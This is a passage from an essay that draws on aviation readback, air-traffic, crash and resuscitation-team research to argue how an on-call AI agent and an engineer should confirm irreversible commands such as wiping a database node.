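Truck 1's crew repeated the clearance within about three seconds, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that they repeated it wrongly. But the clearance itself was wrong, because the controller had given the same runway to the jet two minutes earlier. A readback checks whether the receiver heard what the sender said, so this one worked as designed despite the controller's mistake.

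A correct readback can still give the sender a second chance to notice a mistake. Five seconds after the readback, the controller told the truck's crew to stop, though the NTSB does not say what prompted the call. By then the truck was moving. If the crew had waited for the controller to answer the readback, the truck would have been stationary when the call came.

Information contradicting the clearance was available outside the conversation. The red lights at the crossing come on automatically when an aircraft is approaching to land. They were lit before Truck 1 asked to cross and stayed lit until the truck reached the edge of the runway, about three seconds before the collision. The driver of Truck 7 heard the clearance, then saw the jet and called "stop stop stop" over the radio. The tower's system for tracking ground movements and warning of conflicts raised no alarm. None of the seven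 vehicles carried a transponder, and the system showed them as only two objects.

An engineer's "yes" to an agent's readback therefore doesn't settle whether the instruction was right. If the engineer names the wrong node, the agent can read the name back perfectly and the engineer can honestly approve it. The agent's equivalent of the red lights is to look up what the named node is doing. If the lookup shows that the node is serving live customers, the agent should hold the command and report this, even after the engineer has approved it.

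The calls to stop failed in a different way. The operator of Truck 1's water turret told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but did not know who it was for. He then heard "Truck 1 stop stop stop", realised the call was for his truck, and noticed that it had already entered the runway.

The wording helps explain his confusion. Sisak and Funk, in *NTSB report reveals seconds of missed warnings before deadly NYC ARFF runway*, quote the controller as saying "stop" four times, then "Truck 1", then "stop" four more times. Immediately before that, the controller had been giving another aircraft an instruction, which in the audio released by news outlets was also to stop. John Cox, a safety consultant, told Sisak and Funk that the driver might understandably have missed that the first call was for the truck, since it did not begin with the truck's name.

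At the first call, the truck was moving at little more than 10 knots with about 400 feet to go, so a crew that recognised the order at once could probably have stopped well short of the runway. By the second call, eight seconds later, it was doing 29 mph with about 100 feet left. An urgent command should therefore start with the name of whoever must obey it. Saying the name takes about a second, but it gives the right listener a reason to act on the first word of the order.

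The same problem can arise when several agents share a chat channel and an engineer types "stop". Each agent has to work out whether the message is for it. An agent in doubt should normally pause, because pausing usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. Truck 1 would have lost only a few seconds by braking for an order meant for someone else.

The NTSB's report is preliminary and gives no probable cause. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, warned against blaming the controllers or calling them distracted, and described a heavy workload, according to *Fire truck in deadly LaGuardia crash lacked equipment needed to trigger warning* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Delays had more than doubled the number of flights scheduled after 10 p.m. *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA moved in August to dismiss two controllers who had reportedly left about an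 hour early on the night of the collision. Investigators have not established whether their absence contributed to it.

### What carries over to AI agents

Air traffic control requires readbacks where a mistake would be serious. The same rule is easy to apply to AI agents, and software can apply it more consistently than people do. A harness can keep a short list of command types and block any command of those types until the agent has stated the command's target and received an answer. Just as aviation's list covers runways, levels and headings but not the weather, an agent's could cover deletions, shutdowns and outgoing messages but not searches.

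Short messages also help, though they help the engineer checking the readback more than the agent. An instruction stays in the agent's context instead of fading after two seconds as speech does, but the engineer relies on human memory and has other work to do. A readback of an irreversible command should therefore be sent on its own, as a take-off clearance is. If an agent asks for approval of a twelve-step plan that wipes a node at step nine, the engineer can easily miss that step.

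The errors on the tower tapes also show the risk of similar names. A quarter of them swapped the left and right runways of the same number, much like confusing db1 with db2. Cardosi recommends using full call signs and giving a warning whenever two similar ones are on the same frequency. An agent could do both by giving the node's full name and adding that another node has a similar name.

Companies could also measure r themselves. A 2025 ICAO audit form records whether the controller passed the correct clearance, whether the pilot read it back, whether the readback revealed a discrepancy, and what the controller did about it. An agent's logs could include the same information. Real errors may be rare, so drills would help. Cardosi suggests adding wrong readbacks to controller training scenarios. An agent in a simulated outage could likewise read back the wrong node on purpose while the company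 counts how many engineers notice.

Until someone runs such drills, 90% looks like an optimistic value for r. Controllers listen for errors as part of their job, yet they missed more than a third of them in Cardosi's study. On-call engineers aren't trained to do this, but they have far fewer messages to check and each one stays on the screen, so their rate could be higher or lower than the controllers' 63%.

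Agents and engineers also lack the standard phrases that pilots and controllers share, such as "hold short of runway 4", which mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. An engineer might say "the stuck node" when two nodes fit that description. A company can agree on node names and a few command words in advance, but the agent should expect engineers to ignore them during an outage, so it should translate the request into exact names before reading it back.

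The largest difference is that a controller is always listening. In its handbook, the FAA tells controllers to monitor their assigned frequencies continuously, so a pilot's readback reaches someone within seconds. Aviation can therefore require readbacks without calculating whether each is worth the wait, whereas the on-call agent may wait half an hour for a reply. An agent could copy the handbook's procedure for when a pilot doesn't respond, in which the controller tries to re-establish contact and, if that fails, tells a supervisor.

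After reading back an instruction, a pilot goes ahead unless the controller objects. The controller's silence is some evidence that the readback was right, because the controller is on duty and listening. An agent that asks an engineer to confirm which node to wipe should wait for an explicit yes, because an engineer who doesn't reply may not have seen the message.

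## Closed-loop communication in resuscitation teams

Resuscitation teams, which treat patients whose breathing or circulation is failing, learn a routine called closed-loop communication. The person who receives an order repeats it, as a pilot does in a readback, and the person who gave the order then answers the repetition. The routine came into medicine through team training modelled on aviation. It also has to make clear who should carry out the order. Air traffic controllers mostly avoid this problem because they start with a call sign, but a doctor may tell a room of ten people that the patient needs a drip, and each of them may assume that somebody else is setting it up.

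### One drug order

Suppose the team leader wants the patient to have a painkiller and says, "Anna, give 50 micrograms of fentanyl, IV." This call-out names the receiver, the drug, the dose and the route (IV means into a vein). Anna repeats, "50 micrograms of fentanyl, IV." The leader answers, "Correct," and only then does Anna inject the drug. Afterwards she reports, "Fentanyl 50 is in," so the leader knows when the patient got it and nobody gives a second dose.

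The repetition and the "Correct" check the content of the order before anyone acts. Anna's name identifies who has the task, and her final report shows whether it is finished.

Repeating an order back can also make it more exact. In an example from the Victorian State Trauma System in Australia, the leader asks James for a "large bore" IV line, and James asks whether that means 16-gauge. The leader replies "Correct", confirming a size that the original order did not specify.

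The leader stands a few feet away, so the check takes perhaps five seconds, and at that speed almost any irreversible order is worth repeating. If the engineer in the stuck-node example could reply that quickly, the break-even probability of error would be about 0.1%, compared with 2.2% for a two-minute reply.

### Faster orders in paediatric trauma

The evidence most favourable to closed-loop communication comes from a children's trauma centre in the New York area. El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, reviewed videos of 89 trauma cases from January to September 2016. Two reviewers independently classified 387 spoken orders from team leaders and timed how long the team took to complete them. An order counted as closed-loop if the leader gave it audibly to a particular person, that person repeated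 it, and the leader acknowledged the repetition. Only 101 orders (26%) met this definition.

Teams completed closed-loop orders at 3.6 times the rate of other orders (hazard ratio, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3). This means that, at any given moment, an outstanding closed-loop order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed in the next instant as an outstanding order given without closed-loop communication. The average order took 3.85 minutes. If the chance of completion stayed constant over time, closed-loop orders would average about 1.3 minutes and the rest about 4.7 minutes.

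Closed-loop communication adds a few seconds of talk but could plausibly save as much time. An order addressed to no one may not be carried out until someone volunteers or the leader notices that nothing has happened. A nurse who didn't hear the dose has to come back and ask for it. *Assessment of Non-Routine Events and Significant Physiological Disturbances during Emergency Department Evaluation*, a video study of children with head injuries, describes a similar delay in reports to the team's leaders. Bedside staff often had to repeat their findings, and they stopped what they were doing each time.

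But the loop may not have caused the whole difference. People seldom repeat an order unless they have heard it and are ready to take it on, so some of the orders with a closed loop would have been quick anyway. For example, if a nurse has both hands full and stays silent, the order will be late whatever the leader says.

Leaders who use the loop may also run better teams in other ways. For example, *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* (Aaberg, Johannesen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of another paediatric emergency department, where teams scored higher on teamwork when their leader gave a structured call-out. The effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the same leaders appearing in several cases.

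The type of order could also affect speed, because some tasks take longer than others, so El-Shafy and colleagues analysed each type separately. According to Aaberg and colleagues, closed-loop orders were faster for drugs, IV lines and laboratory tests, but the difference for IV fluids was not significant. The mix of orders therefore can't explain the whole difference in speed, although leaders may still have closed the loop on the most urgent orders of each type.

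The study's largest problem as evidence on readback is that it barely separates repeating an order from naming its receiver. Leaders addressed only 126 of the 387 orders to a particular person, including, by definition, all 101 closed-loop orders. Of the other 286 orders, 261 (91%) were addressed to nobody in particular. The study thus mostly compares "Anna, give the fentanyl", with a repetition, against "we need some fentanyl", without one. Much of the gain could come from naming the receiver. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would need many orders that named a receiver but were not repeated, and this study had at most 25.

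When an engineer messages a single on-call agent, it is already clear who will do the work. Having the agent read the command back will therefore probably delay the task rather than triple its speed.

### Loops that go with slower decisions

In a Swedish simulation, the effect of closed-loop communication seemed to depend on who started it. Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues (*Trauma teams and time to early management*, 2016) filmed 16 teams of six hospital staff treating a manikin programmed to simulate severe blood loss. They measured how long each team took to decide on surgery, and an instructor stopped the exercise after 15 minutes. Eight teams made the decision, in about 4 to 13 minutes, and the other eight had not made it when the exercise ended.

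| Type of communication | Hazard ratio for deciding on surgery | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loops opened by the leader | 3.88 | 1.02–14.69 |
| Call-outs by other team members | 0.82 | 0.71–0.96 |
| Closed loops opened by other team members | 0.23 | 0.08–0.71 |

A ratio above 1 means that teams with more of that communication tended to decide sooner. The model used counts, so each ratio is for one additional loop or call-out. Härgestam and colleagues suggest that communication from many members may overload a team, because possibly conflicting commands from several people delay the key tasks. Bhangu (2022) found a similar problem in videos of real trauma care, where low communication scores reflected parallel conversations as well as incomplete loops.

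The Swedish results are uncertain. Only eight teams decided on surgery, which is very few for a statistical model that began with six variables, and the interval for the leader's loops almost includes 1. The raw counts also don't show that loops help in general. The eight teams that decided on surgery completed 15 loops in total, compared with 30 for the eight that didn't, so if loops help, the benefit depends heavily on who starts them.

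Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a team that can't agree on what to do has more to talk about. Richard Falcone, a surgeon who reviewed the paper before publication, also objected in BMJ Open's *Peer Review History* that the time taken to decide on surgery can't show whether members' remarks helped in other ways, such as by revealing another injury or getting fluids started sooner. In response, the researchers deleted a speculative sentence about overload from their conclusion, though the idea remains in the paper as a possible explanation.

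Overload is still a reasonable worry for AI agents. An agent that questions an engineer is in the position of a team member, and in an outage other agents may be asking too. Suppose ten agents each have a question and the engineer takes 30 seconds to answer one. The first agent waits 30 seconds and the tenth waits five minutes. With the stuck-node figures, the longer wait raises the break-even probability from about 0.6% for the first agent to 5.6% for the tenth. The simplest remedy is to put questions about irreversible commands at the front of the queue.

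An agent should still report a danger. Under the training guidelines that Härgestam and colleagues cite, team members should speak up when the patient's condition changes in an important way. Similarly, an agent should speak up if it discovers customer traffic on the node it has been told to wipe.

### How often teams close the loop

Published figures for how often teams use the loop range from under 4% to over 70%, mainly because researchers count different things.

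The low figure comes from *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* (2024), which coded everything staff said in four real and four simulated trauma cases at a Swedish regional hospital. The researchers counted a call-out and a repetition alone as a loop, but they did not count a bare "yes" as a repetition.

The high figure comes from *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study at a trauma centre in Milwaukee. A medical student stood within five feet of the team leader and recorded 186 orders for drugs and blood. The researchers counted a loop as closed whenever the nurse repeated the order, even if the leader didn't answer.

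| Study | What counted as a loop | How often |
|---|---|---|
| El-Shafy and colleagues | Named receiver, repetition and acknowledgement | 26.1% of orders |
| Härgestam and colleagues | Call-out, reply and verification | 14% of call-outs |
| Swedish study of 2024, real care | At least a call-out and a repetition | 3.6% of utterances |
| Swedish study of 2024, simulation | The same | 7.7% of utterances |
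| Ryan and colleagues, drugs | Any repetition by the nurse | 73.5% of orders |
| Ryan and colleagues, blood | Any repetition by the nurse | 61.9% of orders |

The 3.6% looks worse than it is, because most of what people say in a trauma room is not an order. In the real cases, about 64% of utterances dealt with information, such as a blood pressure reading, and only 26% with tasks. But only 2.0% of the utterances about tasks belonged to a loop, compared with 4.8% of those about information. Confirmations made up 17% of everything said in the real cases, but across the real and simulated cases, fewer than one confirmation in ten was part of a loop. People often answered "yes" or "okay", which shows that they heard something but not what they heard.

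Teams used the loop about twice as often in simulation as in real care. The researchers suspect a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because someone is observing them. With four teams in each group, the exact difference is uncertain. Engineers may also follow the procedure more carefully in a drill than at night during an outage, so a company that uses drills to measure how often they catch a wrong readback could overestimate r.

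Closed-loop communication can't begin unless someone speaks and someone else hears them. In *Communication during trauma resuscitation*, Bergs, Rutten and colleagues (2005) recorded 193 cases in Rotterdam to find out whether the doctors examining a patient passed on what they found. They scored each step of the standard examination, which covers the airway, breathing, circulation, consciousness and then the rest of the body. In the larger team, which treated the more seriously injured patients, communication was audible in 56% of the steps and understandable in 44%. In the smaller team, the figures were 43% and 33%.

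The "not audible" percentages include steps at which nobody spoke, and they reflect what a microphone above the patient picked up, so they don't show that colleagues missed half of what the doctors said. But the larger team communicated understandably about the airway in only 38% of cases, and Bergs and colleagues point out that this deprived other team members of the chance to prepare drugs for inserting a breathing tube.

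Ryan and colleagues later made the result sound worse by citing it as showing that only 16% of verbal orders were audible and 6% understandable. Those figures are for findings, not orders, and come from the smaller team at a single step, the check of the undressed patient for other injuries. The two American studies found much higher audibility for orders, at 96% in New York and 78% for drug orders in Milwaukee.

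### Errors and deaths

Teams adopted closed-loop communication to prevent misunderstandings, but most researchers have measured speed. Aaberg and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2024 for studies linking a leader's communication to the results of hospital emergency teams. They found eight, all observational. In each, the leader's communication was associated with some measure of performance, usually time, the quality of treatment or a rating of teamwork.

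Only one of the eight studies measured deaths. It covered 441 trauma patients with low blood pressure at 19 American centres. Teams with better scores for leadership and communication moved their patients to the next phase of care sooner, but the scores had no detectable relation to how many patients died in hospital. The scores also covered much more than closed-loop communication.

According to the systematic review *What Is the Clinical Evidence Supporting Trauma Team Training (TTT)*, trained teams got patients to the scanner and the operating theatre sooner, but deaths did not fall significantly. In one study, mortality dropped from 13.1% to 8.5%, a change that could be due to chance. Survival depends heavily on the injuries themselves, so a modest benefit from better communication would be hard to detect without a very large study. These results don't show whether such a benefit exists.

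More recent work still doesn't show that closed-loop communication prevents errors. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (2025), a randomised pilot trial in veterinary training, measured how often people used closed-loop communication. *Unravelling technical domain barriers and non-technical skill barriers among interprofessional teams* (2026) surveyed hospital staff about cardiac arrests and found that a lack of closed-loop communication predicted poor scores for teamwork skills, but it relied on what staff perceived.

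*Human factors in resuscitation* describes an older simulation of a paediatric emergency in which doctors gave 125 drug orders. Nine orders specified a wrong dose, and the team intercepted five of them before giving the drug. That is 56%, close to the 63% of readback errors that controllers caught in Cardosi's tower recordings, though nine errors are far too few for a precise estimate. The description doesn't attribute the five catches to anyone repeating the order, so the rate measures the team's general alertness. If engineers caught 56% of wrong targets, the break-even probability for a two-minute reply would be about 3.6%.

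### Taking a task and confirming its target

In the same simulation, another 21 orders gave no exact dose. Repeating an order like that leaves the receiver guessing.

Ryan and colleagues found that only 14% of drug orders were complete, meaning that they included the drug, the dose and the route. About a quarter omitted even the name of the drug, as in "Give another 50 mcg." Most of the missing items were routes, which staff can usually infer because they give most emergency drugs into a vein. If the route had not been required, 58% of the orders would have been complete.

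Orders for blood were worse. The department kept both packed red cells and whole blood, and both O-positive and O-negative types. None of the 21 orders specified both the product and the type, and 11 specified neither, as in "Hang a unit of blood." A nurse could answer "Hanging a unit of blood", hear "Correct", and still have to choose the bag. The loop would be closed and everyone would know who had the task, but nobody would have confirmed which blood to use. Reading back "the stuck node" likewise doesn't confirm which node is meant.

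The study began because of such an accident. After an incomplete order, a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood, which can endanger a later pregnancy. The paper doesn't mention whether anyone repeated the order. If a nurse had read the label aloud ("O positive, whole blood") before starting the transfusion, the leader would at least have had a chance to object.

A second weakness in Milwaukee was that nurses often repeated orders too late. The researchers recorded the timing of the repetition for 60 orders, and in 34 of them (57%) the nurse spoke only after giving the drug or blood. A late repetition usefully tells the leader that the task is done, but it can't prevent a mistake. Likewise, when an agent says "I have wiped db1", it is too late for anyone to correct the target. An agent's log should record confirmations made before a command separately from reports made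 after it. Otherwise, a company could count reports of finished deletions as evidence that its agents confirm targets.

Medicine also lacks an equivalent of aviation's list of items pilots must read back. Ryan and colleagues found no clear standard for what a spoken order in a resuscitation should contain, so a group at their hospital wrote one. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, a survey of 92 staff at a public hospital, lists choosing what to read back among the greatest difficulties in setting up a programme. The choice is easier for an agent's commands. For a deletion, reading back the object's exact name, its environment and the amount of data covers all three errors of scope.

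None of these studies tested whether closed-loop communication catches an order directed at the wrong patient, which would be the closest medical equivalent of wiping the wrong node. That mistake is less likely in a trauma room because the leader and the nurse are usually looking at the same person. The engineer and the agent don't share a view of the node, so a readback has to describe it in terms the engineer can recognise.

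Closed-loop communication also makes sure that someone has taken the task, which is useful when several agents read the same channel. If an engineer writes "restart the cache", all of them may do it, or each may leave it to another. One agent can prevent this by announcing that it has the task and reporting when it has finished. The announcement doesn't require an answer from the engineer, so it adds almost no delay.

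## Which checks emergency procedures keep and which they drop

A nurse takes about five seconds to repeat a drug order. In some emergencies even that delay does harm, so the people who write emergency procedures have to decide beforehand which checks are worth the time. Because they have time to think and can often learn from a fatal accident, their procedures are a useful guide for an AI agent that must act quickly. However, the procedures are based mostly on expert judgement. Of the checks below, only the pause before a defibrillator shock comes with measurements of the harm caused by the delay.

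### Acting first and reporting afterwards

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, called ACAS in regulations and usually TCAS by pilots. When another aircraft comes too close, the system first issues a traffic advisory, a warning for the crew to get ready. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction on how to climb or descend.

Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the crew must follow a resolution advisory immediately, without first asking the air traffic controller to confirm it, even if the controller has told them to do something else. They notify the controller as soon as their workload allows, and return to their earlier clearance when the conflict is over.

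One reason is time. According to ICAO, resolution advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. A ten-second exchange with the controller would use roughly 30% to 67% of that.

Asking the controller could also produce a worse answer. When both aircraft have the system, their advisories complement each other, so one crew climbs while the other descends. A controller who doesn't know about the advisories can easily send one of them the wrong way. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, cites the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. One crew descended on the controller's instruction when its advisory was to climb, and the other crew followed its own advisory to descend.

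Crews also cannot safely check an advisory by looking out of the window. ICAO warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, particularly at night, so they could judge it by the wrong aircraft. Even so, EASA (2013), the European aviation safety agency, warned that some crews may read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they see.

Following a needless advisory usually does little harm, because the crew changes course as little as possible and then returns to the original course. The rules make exceptions where following an advisory could do serious harm. The crew need not follow an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, windshear or approaching ground take precedence.

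The permission to act without asking is also limited to resolution advisories. Until one is issued, the crew must obey the controller. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes crews who ignored a controller's instructions after only a traffic advisory, and explains why their manoeuvres were unnecessary.

A company could give an agent a similarly narrow permission, such as cutting a node off from traffic when a particular alarm goes off and reporting it afterwards. The agent's own impression that a situation is urgent should not be enough to use that permission, just as a traffic advisory alone does not authorize a pilot to depart from a clearance.

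### Obeying an order to stop

Someone who hears "stop" can usually stop first and then check who the order was for, as the fire truck's crew at LaGuardia could have done.

Suppose the agent in the stuck-node example is about to wipe a node when "stop" appears in a channel it shares with other agents. Pausing for a minute to find out who the message was for costs $5,000 of outage. Ignoring it costs $500,000 if the engineer has just noticed that the agent has the wrong node. The agent should therefore pause if there is more than a 1% chance that the message was meant for it, and in almost any shared channel the chance is far higher.

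This reasoning applies only when stopping carries little risk, which isn't always true during a take-off. Before each take-off, the crew works out V1, the highest speed at which they can start braking and still stop on the runway. If an engine fails below V1, they stop, but above it they take off and deal with the problem in the air, since regulations require airliners to be able to keep flying after the most critical engine fails at the worst moment.

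The industry report *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (AIA/AECMA, 1998) analysed 79 events from 1959 to 1996 in which a jet's crew mishandled an engine fault that should have been manageable. In 27 of them the crew tried to stop at or above V1, most often after a compressor surge, which can sound like a shotgun fired ten feet away. Fourteen of the 27 ended in accidents, one of them fatal. In every accident that followed an attempt to stop above V1, the aircraft would have flown satisfactorily.

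Those pilots followed the advice "if in doubt, stop." At more than 250 feet per second, they had no time to work out whether it still applied. This is why, before the aircraft moves, crews settle the speed above which the advice no longer applies.

Some software operations have a similar point. An agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both copies unusable. Before starting, the agent should identify which steps it can safely interrupt. If someone tells it to stop during any other step, it should continue only to the next safe stopping point and immediately tell them that it is doing so.

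### Naming the engine before shutting it down

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so shutting down a failed engine is safe. Shutting down the working one can leave the aircraft with no thrust, so crews keep a quick check. One pilot names the engine and puts a hand on its lever, and the other confirms that it is the right lever before the first pilot moves it.

Crews usually have the few seconds this check takes. AIA/AECMA concluded that very few jet engine failures call for an immediate shutdown, and wanted crews to train to act deliberately instead of reacting instantly. Some propeller faults are more urgent because a propeller that is no longer driving the aircraft can cause a lot of drag.

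In January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737 was climbing through 28,300 feet from London to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. Aerossurance's *British Midland Boeing 737-400 G-OBME Fatal Accident, Kegworth 8 January 1989* describes the resulting vibration and smell of fire in the cockpit. According to Albright (2015), the captain concluded from his experience of earlier aircraft that the smoke had to be coming from the right engine, and he very quickly throttled it back. The symptoms eased, so both pilots believed the right engine was the damaged one, and they shut it down. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth about 20 minutes after the blade failed, and 47 people died.

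A spoken confirmation could hardly have helped once both pilots held the same wrong belief. They needed to check their belief against the engines themselves, but neither recognised the real problem from the instruments. Calder reports in *Kegworth* (2019) that many others on board, including three cabin crew, had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots.

Throttling an engine back is reversible, so it may have looked like a safe way to test the diagnosis, but the result was misleading. An agent could make the same mistake by cutting one stuck node off from traffic, seeing the error rate fall, and concluding that this is the node to wipe. The drop is some evidence about which node is causing the outage, but it does not establish which node the engineer has decided the company can do without.

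On TransAsia flight 235, one pilot did ask for the check. Shortly after the aircraft left Taipei on 4 February 2015, the propeller on engine 2 feathered by itself: its blades turned edge-on to the airflow and stopped producing thrust. A poor solder joint in a control unit probably caused this. Engine 1 was working normally. The Aviation Safety Council's *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016) reconstructs the next two minutes from the flight recorders.

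| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52:38 | A warning sounds at 1,200 feet, and the display names engine 2 |
| 10:52:43 | The captain flying says he will pull back engine 1. The other captain asks him to wait and cross-check, but the lever has already moved |
| Just after 10:53:05 | The captain flying pulls engine 1 back further. The other captain says that engine 2 has failed, and he answers "okay" but leaves the lever where it is |
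| 10:53:24 | The lever that cuts off engine 1's fuel is in the shut-off position |
| 10:54:07 | The second captain realises that they have lost both engines |
| 10:54:20 | The crew starts trying to restart engine 1 |
| 10:54:27 | The captain flying says he pulled back the wrong throttle |
| 10:54:35 | The aircraft rolls sharply to the left, then hits an overpass and falls into a river |

Forty-three of the 58 people on board died. The Aviation Safety Council found that the crew acted without first following the documented procedure for identifying the failure. The crew cut off the fuel 46 seconds after the warning, which was long enough for several cross-checks, so haste doesn't excuse the omission.

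Just after 10:53:05, the second captain correctly named the failed engine, and the captain flying agreed but then shut down the other one. Nobody had confirmed that the lever under his hand was for the failed engine. An engineer can similarly approve wiping one node while the agent's command names the other. The harness should compare the node name the engineer approved with the one in the command.

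The crew had also missed two earlier, easier chances to reduce the risk. They skipped the required briefing before take-off, so they were less prepared for an engine problem. Then, four seconds into the take-off roll, the second captain noticed that the system for managing power after an engine failure was not armed. Stopping at that speed would only have delayed the flight. They carried on, and the airline had no clear written policy telling them to stop. A better check might still not have saved the flight, since the captain flying had struggled with engine failures in training and the crew also responded badly to the stall warnings.

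In AIA/AECMA's data, the crew shut down or throttled back a good engine in 27 of the 79 jet events, and a miscommunication with air traffic control led to the same result in one more. In the 75 turboprop events, crews shut down an engine 13 times, and six of those times they shut down the wrong one. Three of the six happened on training flights, after the instructor had deliberately throttled back the other engine.

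These figures show that picking the wrong engine is a leading way for a crew to fail, but they don't give p, the chance of picking the wrong engine when one fails, because AIA/AECMA collected only events in which the crew had responded badly. It noted that crews handle the vast majority of engine malfunctions properly. Wrong-engine errors continued after 1998. A later FAA review listed crews' responses to engine malfunctions among the main risks, and AIN's *Wrong Engine Shutdown Causes Global Express Fatal* (2021) attributes the loss of a US Air Force jet to a crew that misidentified the failed engine.

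An action is reversible in practice only if whoever took it discovers the mistake while there is still time to undo it. Only two of the 27 jet events ended in an accident, presumably because most of the crews noticed in time to restore power. TransAsia's crew noticed its mistake, but the plane was too low to recover. The Kegworth crew had 20 minutes, but the mistake was hard to see because the symptoms had eased.

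### The pause before a defibrillator shock

During a cardiac arrest, chest compressions keep some blood moving. A defibrillator shock can restore a normal rhythm, but it can also injure anyone touching the patient, so the rescuers stop compressions, the operator calls "clear", and everyone steps back. Everyone already knows who the patient is, so the call checks only the scope of the shock, meaning whether the current will reach anyone else.

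Blood flow falls while the rescuers' hands are off the patient. In a study of patients, Edelson and colleagues (2006) counted a shock as successful if it removed the abnormal rhythm for at least five seconds. *Development of the probability of return of spontaneous circulation* reports that successful shocks in their study tended to follow shorter pauses. In animal experiments, longer pauses before the shock led to lower survival.

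Cheskes and colleagues (2011) studied survival in patients whose hearts were in a rhythm that a shock can treat. *Quality of basic life support* reports that survival was worse when the pause before the shock lasted 20 seconds or more, and when the peri-shock pause, from the last compression before the shock to the first one after it, reached 40 seconds. In the study's statistical model, every extra five seconds of peri-shock pause was associated with a 14% lower rate of survival to hospital discharge.

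That decrease is relative and compounds, so a 20-second pause would go with survival about 36% lower than a 5-second pause. If 20% of patients would otherwise survive, a call of "clear" that added three seconds would lower survival by about 1.7 percentage points. Few checks have such well-documented harms, but rescuers still make this one because a shock through a colleague could injure them and leave the patient with fewer rescuers.

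Both human studies report associations, so part of the effect may come from differences between patients or teams. A slow team may also do other things badly, and some hearts may be both harder to read and harder to restart.

*Fuzzy and Sample Entropies as Predictors of Patient Survival* gives some reason for caution. The median pause before its 734 shocks was 21.8 seconds, and the median for survivors was only 1.4 seconds shorter than for those who died. A measure of the heart's electrical activity barely declined during the pause, while successful and unsuccessful shocks already differed on that measure and continued to differ for as long as 16 seconds. But four in five of the pauses lasted between about 18 and 28 seconds, so the data provide little evidence about the benefit of a very short one.

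The pause in compressions also includes reading the heart rhythm and often charging the defibrillator, so rescuers can shorten it without dropping the warning to stand clear. With a manual defibrillator, one person continues compressions while the machine charges, and everyone else can step back. The team then pauses only to read the rhythm, move that last person clear and deliver the shock.

Automated defibrillators, which analyse the rhythm and give spoken instructions, can prevent rescuers from keeping the pause in compressions around a shock short. *Quality of basic life support* cites a guideline target of less than five seconds for this peri-shock pause, and none of the automated models tested met it when rescuers followed the voice prompts strictly. Some models did not permit compressions while charging, and the pause varied almost fourfold between models, so the equipment's design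 determined much of the delay from the rhythm check.

Resuscitation guidelines postpone the pulse check after a shock so that rescuers can resume compressions immediately. *Development of an automatic device performing chest compression and external defibrillation* notes that feeling for a pulse at that point can delay compressions by up to 29 seconds. If the heart has already restarted, a short period of unnecessary compressions does little harm compared with leaving a stopped heart without compressions for half a minute.

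An on-call agent can get ready while it waits for the engineer to choose a node, much as rescuers charge a defibrillator during compressions. It can check that it has the permissions it needs, prepare the command for each candidate and copy whatever data it can. None of this commits anyone to a target, and it lets the wipe start as soon as the engineer answers.

### Spoken orders in a cardiac arrest

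Hospitals prefer doctors to write down their drug orders. *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, from NCC MERP, an American council on medication errors, would limit spoken orders to urgent situations in which nobody can immediately write the order or send it electronically. Even then, it calls for readback.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required whoever receives a verbal order to read back the complete order, according to *Reduce the risks of verbal orders with these steps*. In a full read-back, the nurse writes the order down and then reads it aloud from the record, so the doctor can catch both mishearings and writing errors.

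A nurse preparing drugs during a cardiac arrest may not have a free hand to write down the doctor's order. Instead, the nurse usually does a repeat-back, saying the order back from memory without writing it down. This can still expose a wrong drug or dose before it reaches the patient, but the doctor has no chance to correct the written record.

One hospital described in Relias Media's *Stop poor compliance for verbal order standard* added people to recover part of what the shorter check loses. A scribe was present in critical situations, which left two nurses free to listen to the order. One nurse repeated the order on hearing it, and whoever gave the drug repeated the drug and dose to the doctor before giving it. Unlike many of the repetitions in Milwaukee, this second one came just before the irreversible step.

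Agents don't need this compromise, since the harness can record an order at no cost in time.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Most of these emergency procedures shorten a check or move it earlier. A repeat-back is a shorter read-back. Crews calculate V1 before the aircraft moves, and a resuscitation team can clear most people away while the defibrillator charges. The procedures drop a check mainly where the action is easy to reverse, as when a driver brakes for somebody else's "stop" or a rescuer compresses a heart that has already restarted.

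Continuing a take-off above V1 still involves a check, but the crew does it early, on the ground, when they calculate the speed. Nobody stops to discuss the decision during the take-off, even though the crew can't take it back once the aircraft has used up the runway.

Reversibility can't fully explain which checks emergency procedures drop, as collision avoidance shows. A crew can easily undo a needless climb, but not a climb into another aircraft, and with 15 seconds left they may have no time to correct it. They must still follow the advisory, even though the possible loss is as large as in any case here.

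Under the decision rule, a confirmation is worth its delay only if it can catch an error. The chance that it will, r, falls to almost zero when the answer would arrive too late or come from someone who knows less than the person asking. Both can be true when a crew with a resolution advisory asks a controller. Procedures therefore also drop a check when no one could give a useful answer in time, as long as there is a signal reliable enough to act on without it.

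That last condition matters for an agent whose engineer is slow to reply. Delay can make asking useless for both the agent and the pilot. However, a resolution advisory comes from equipment that has been tracking the other aircraft, while an agent with two equally likely nodes can only guess. The decision rule may still favour acting if the outage will do more harm than losing the records, but no procedure described here lets a crew choose between two engines by guessing.

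## Why people approve wrong commands, and what a confirmation should say

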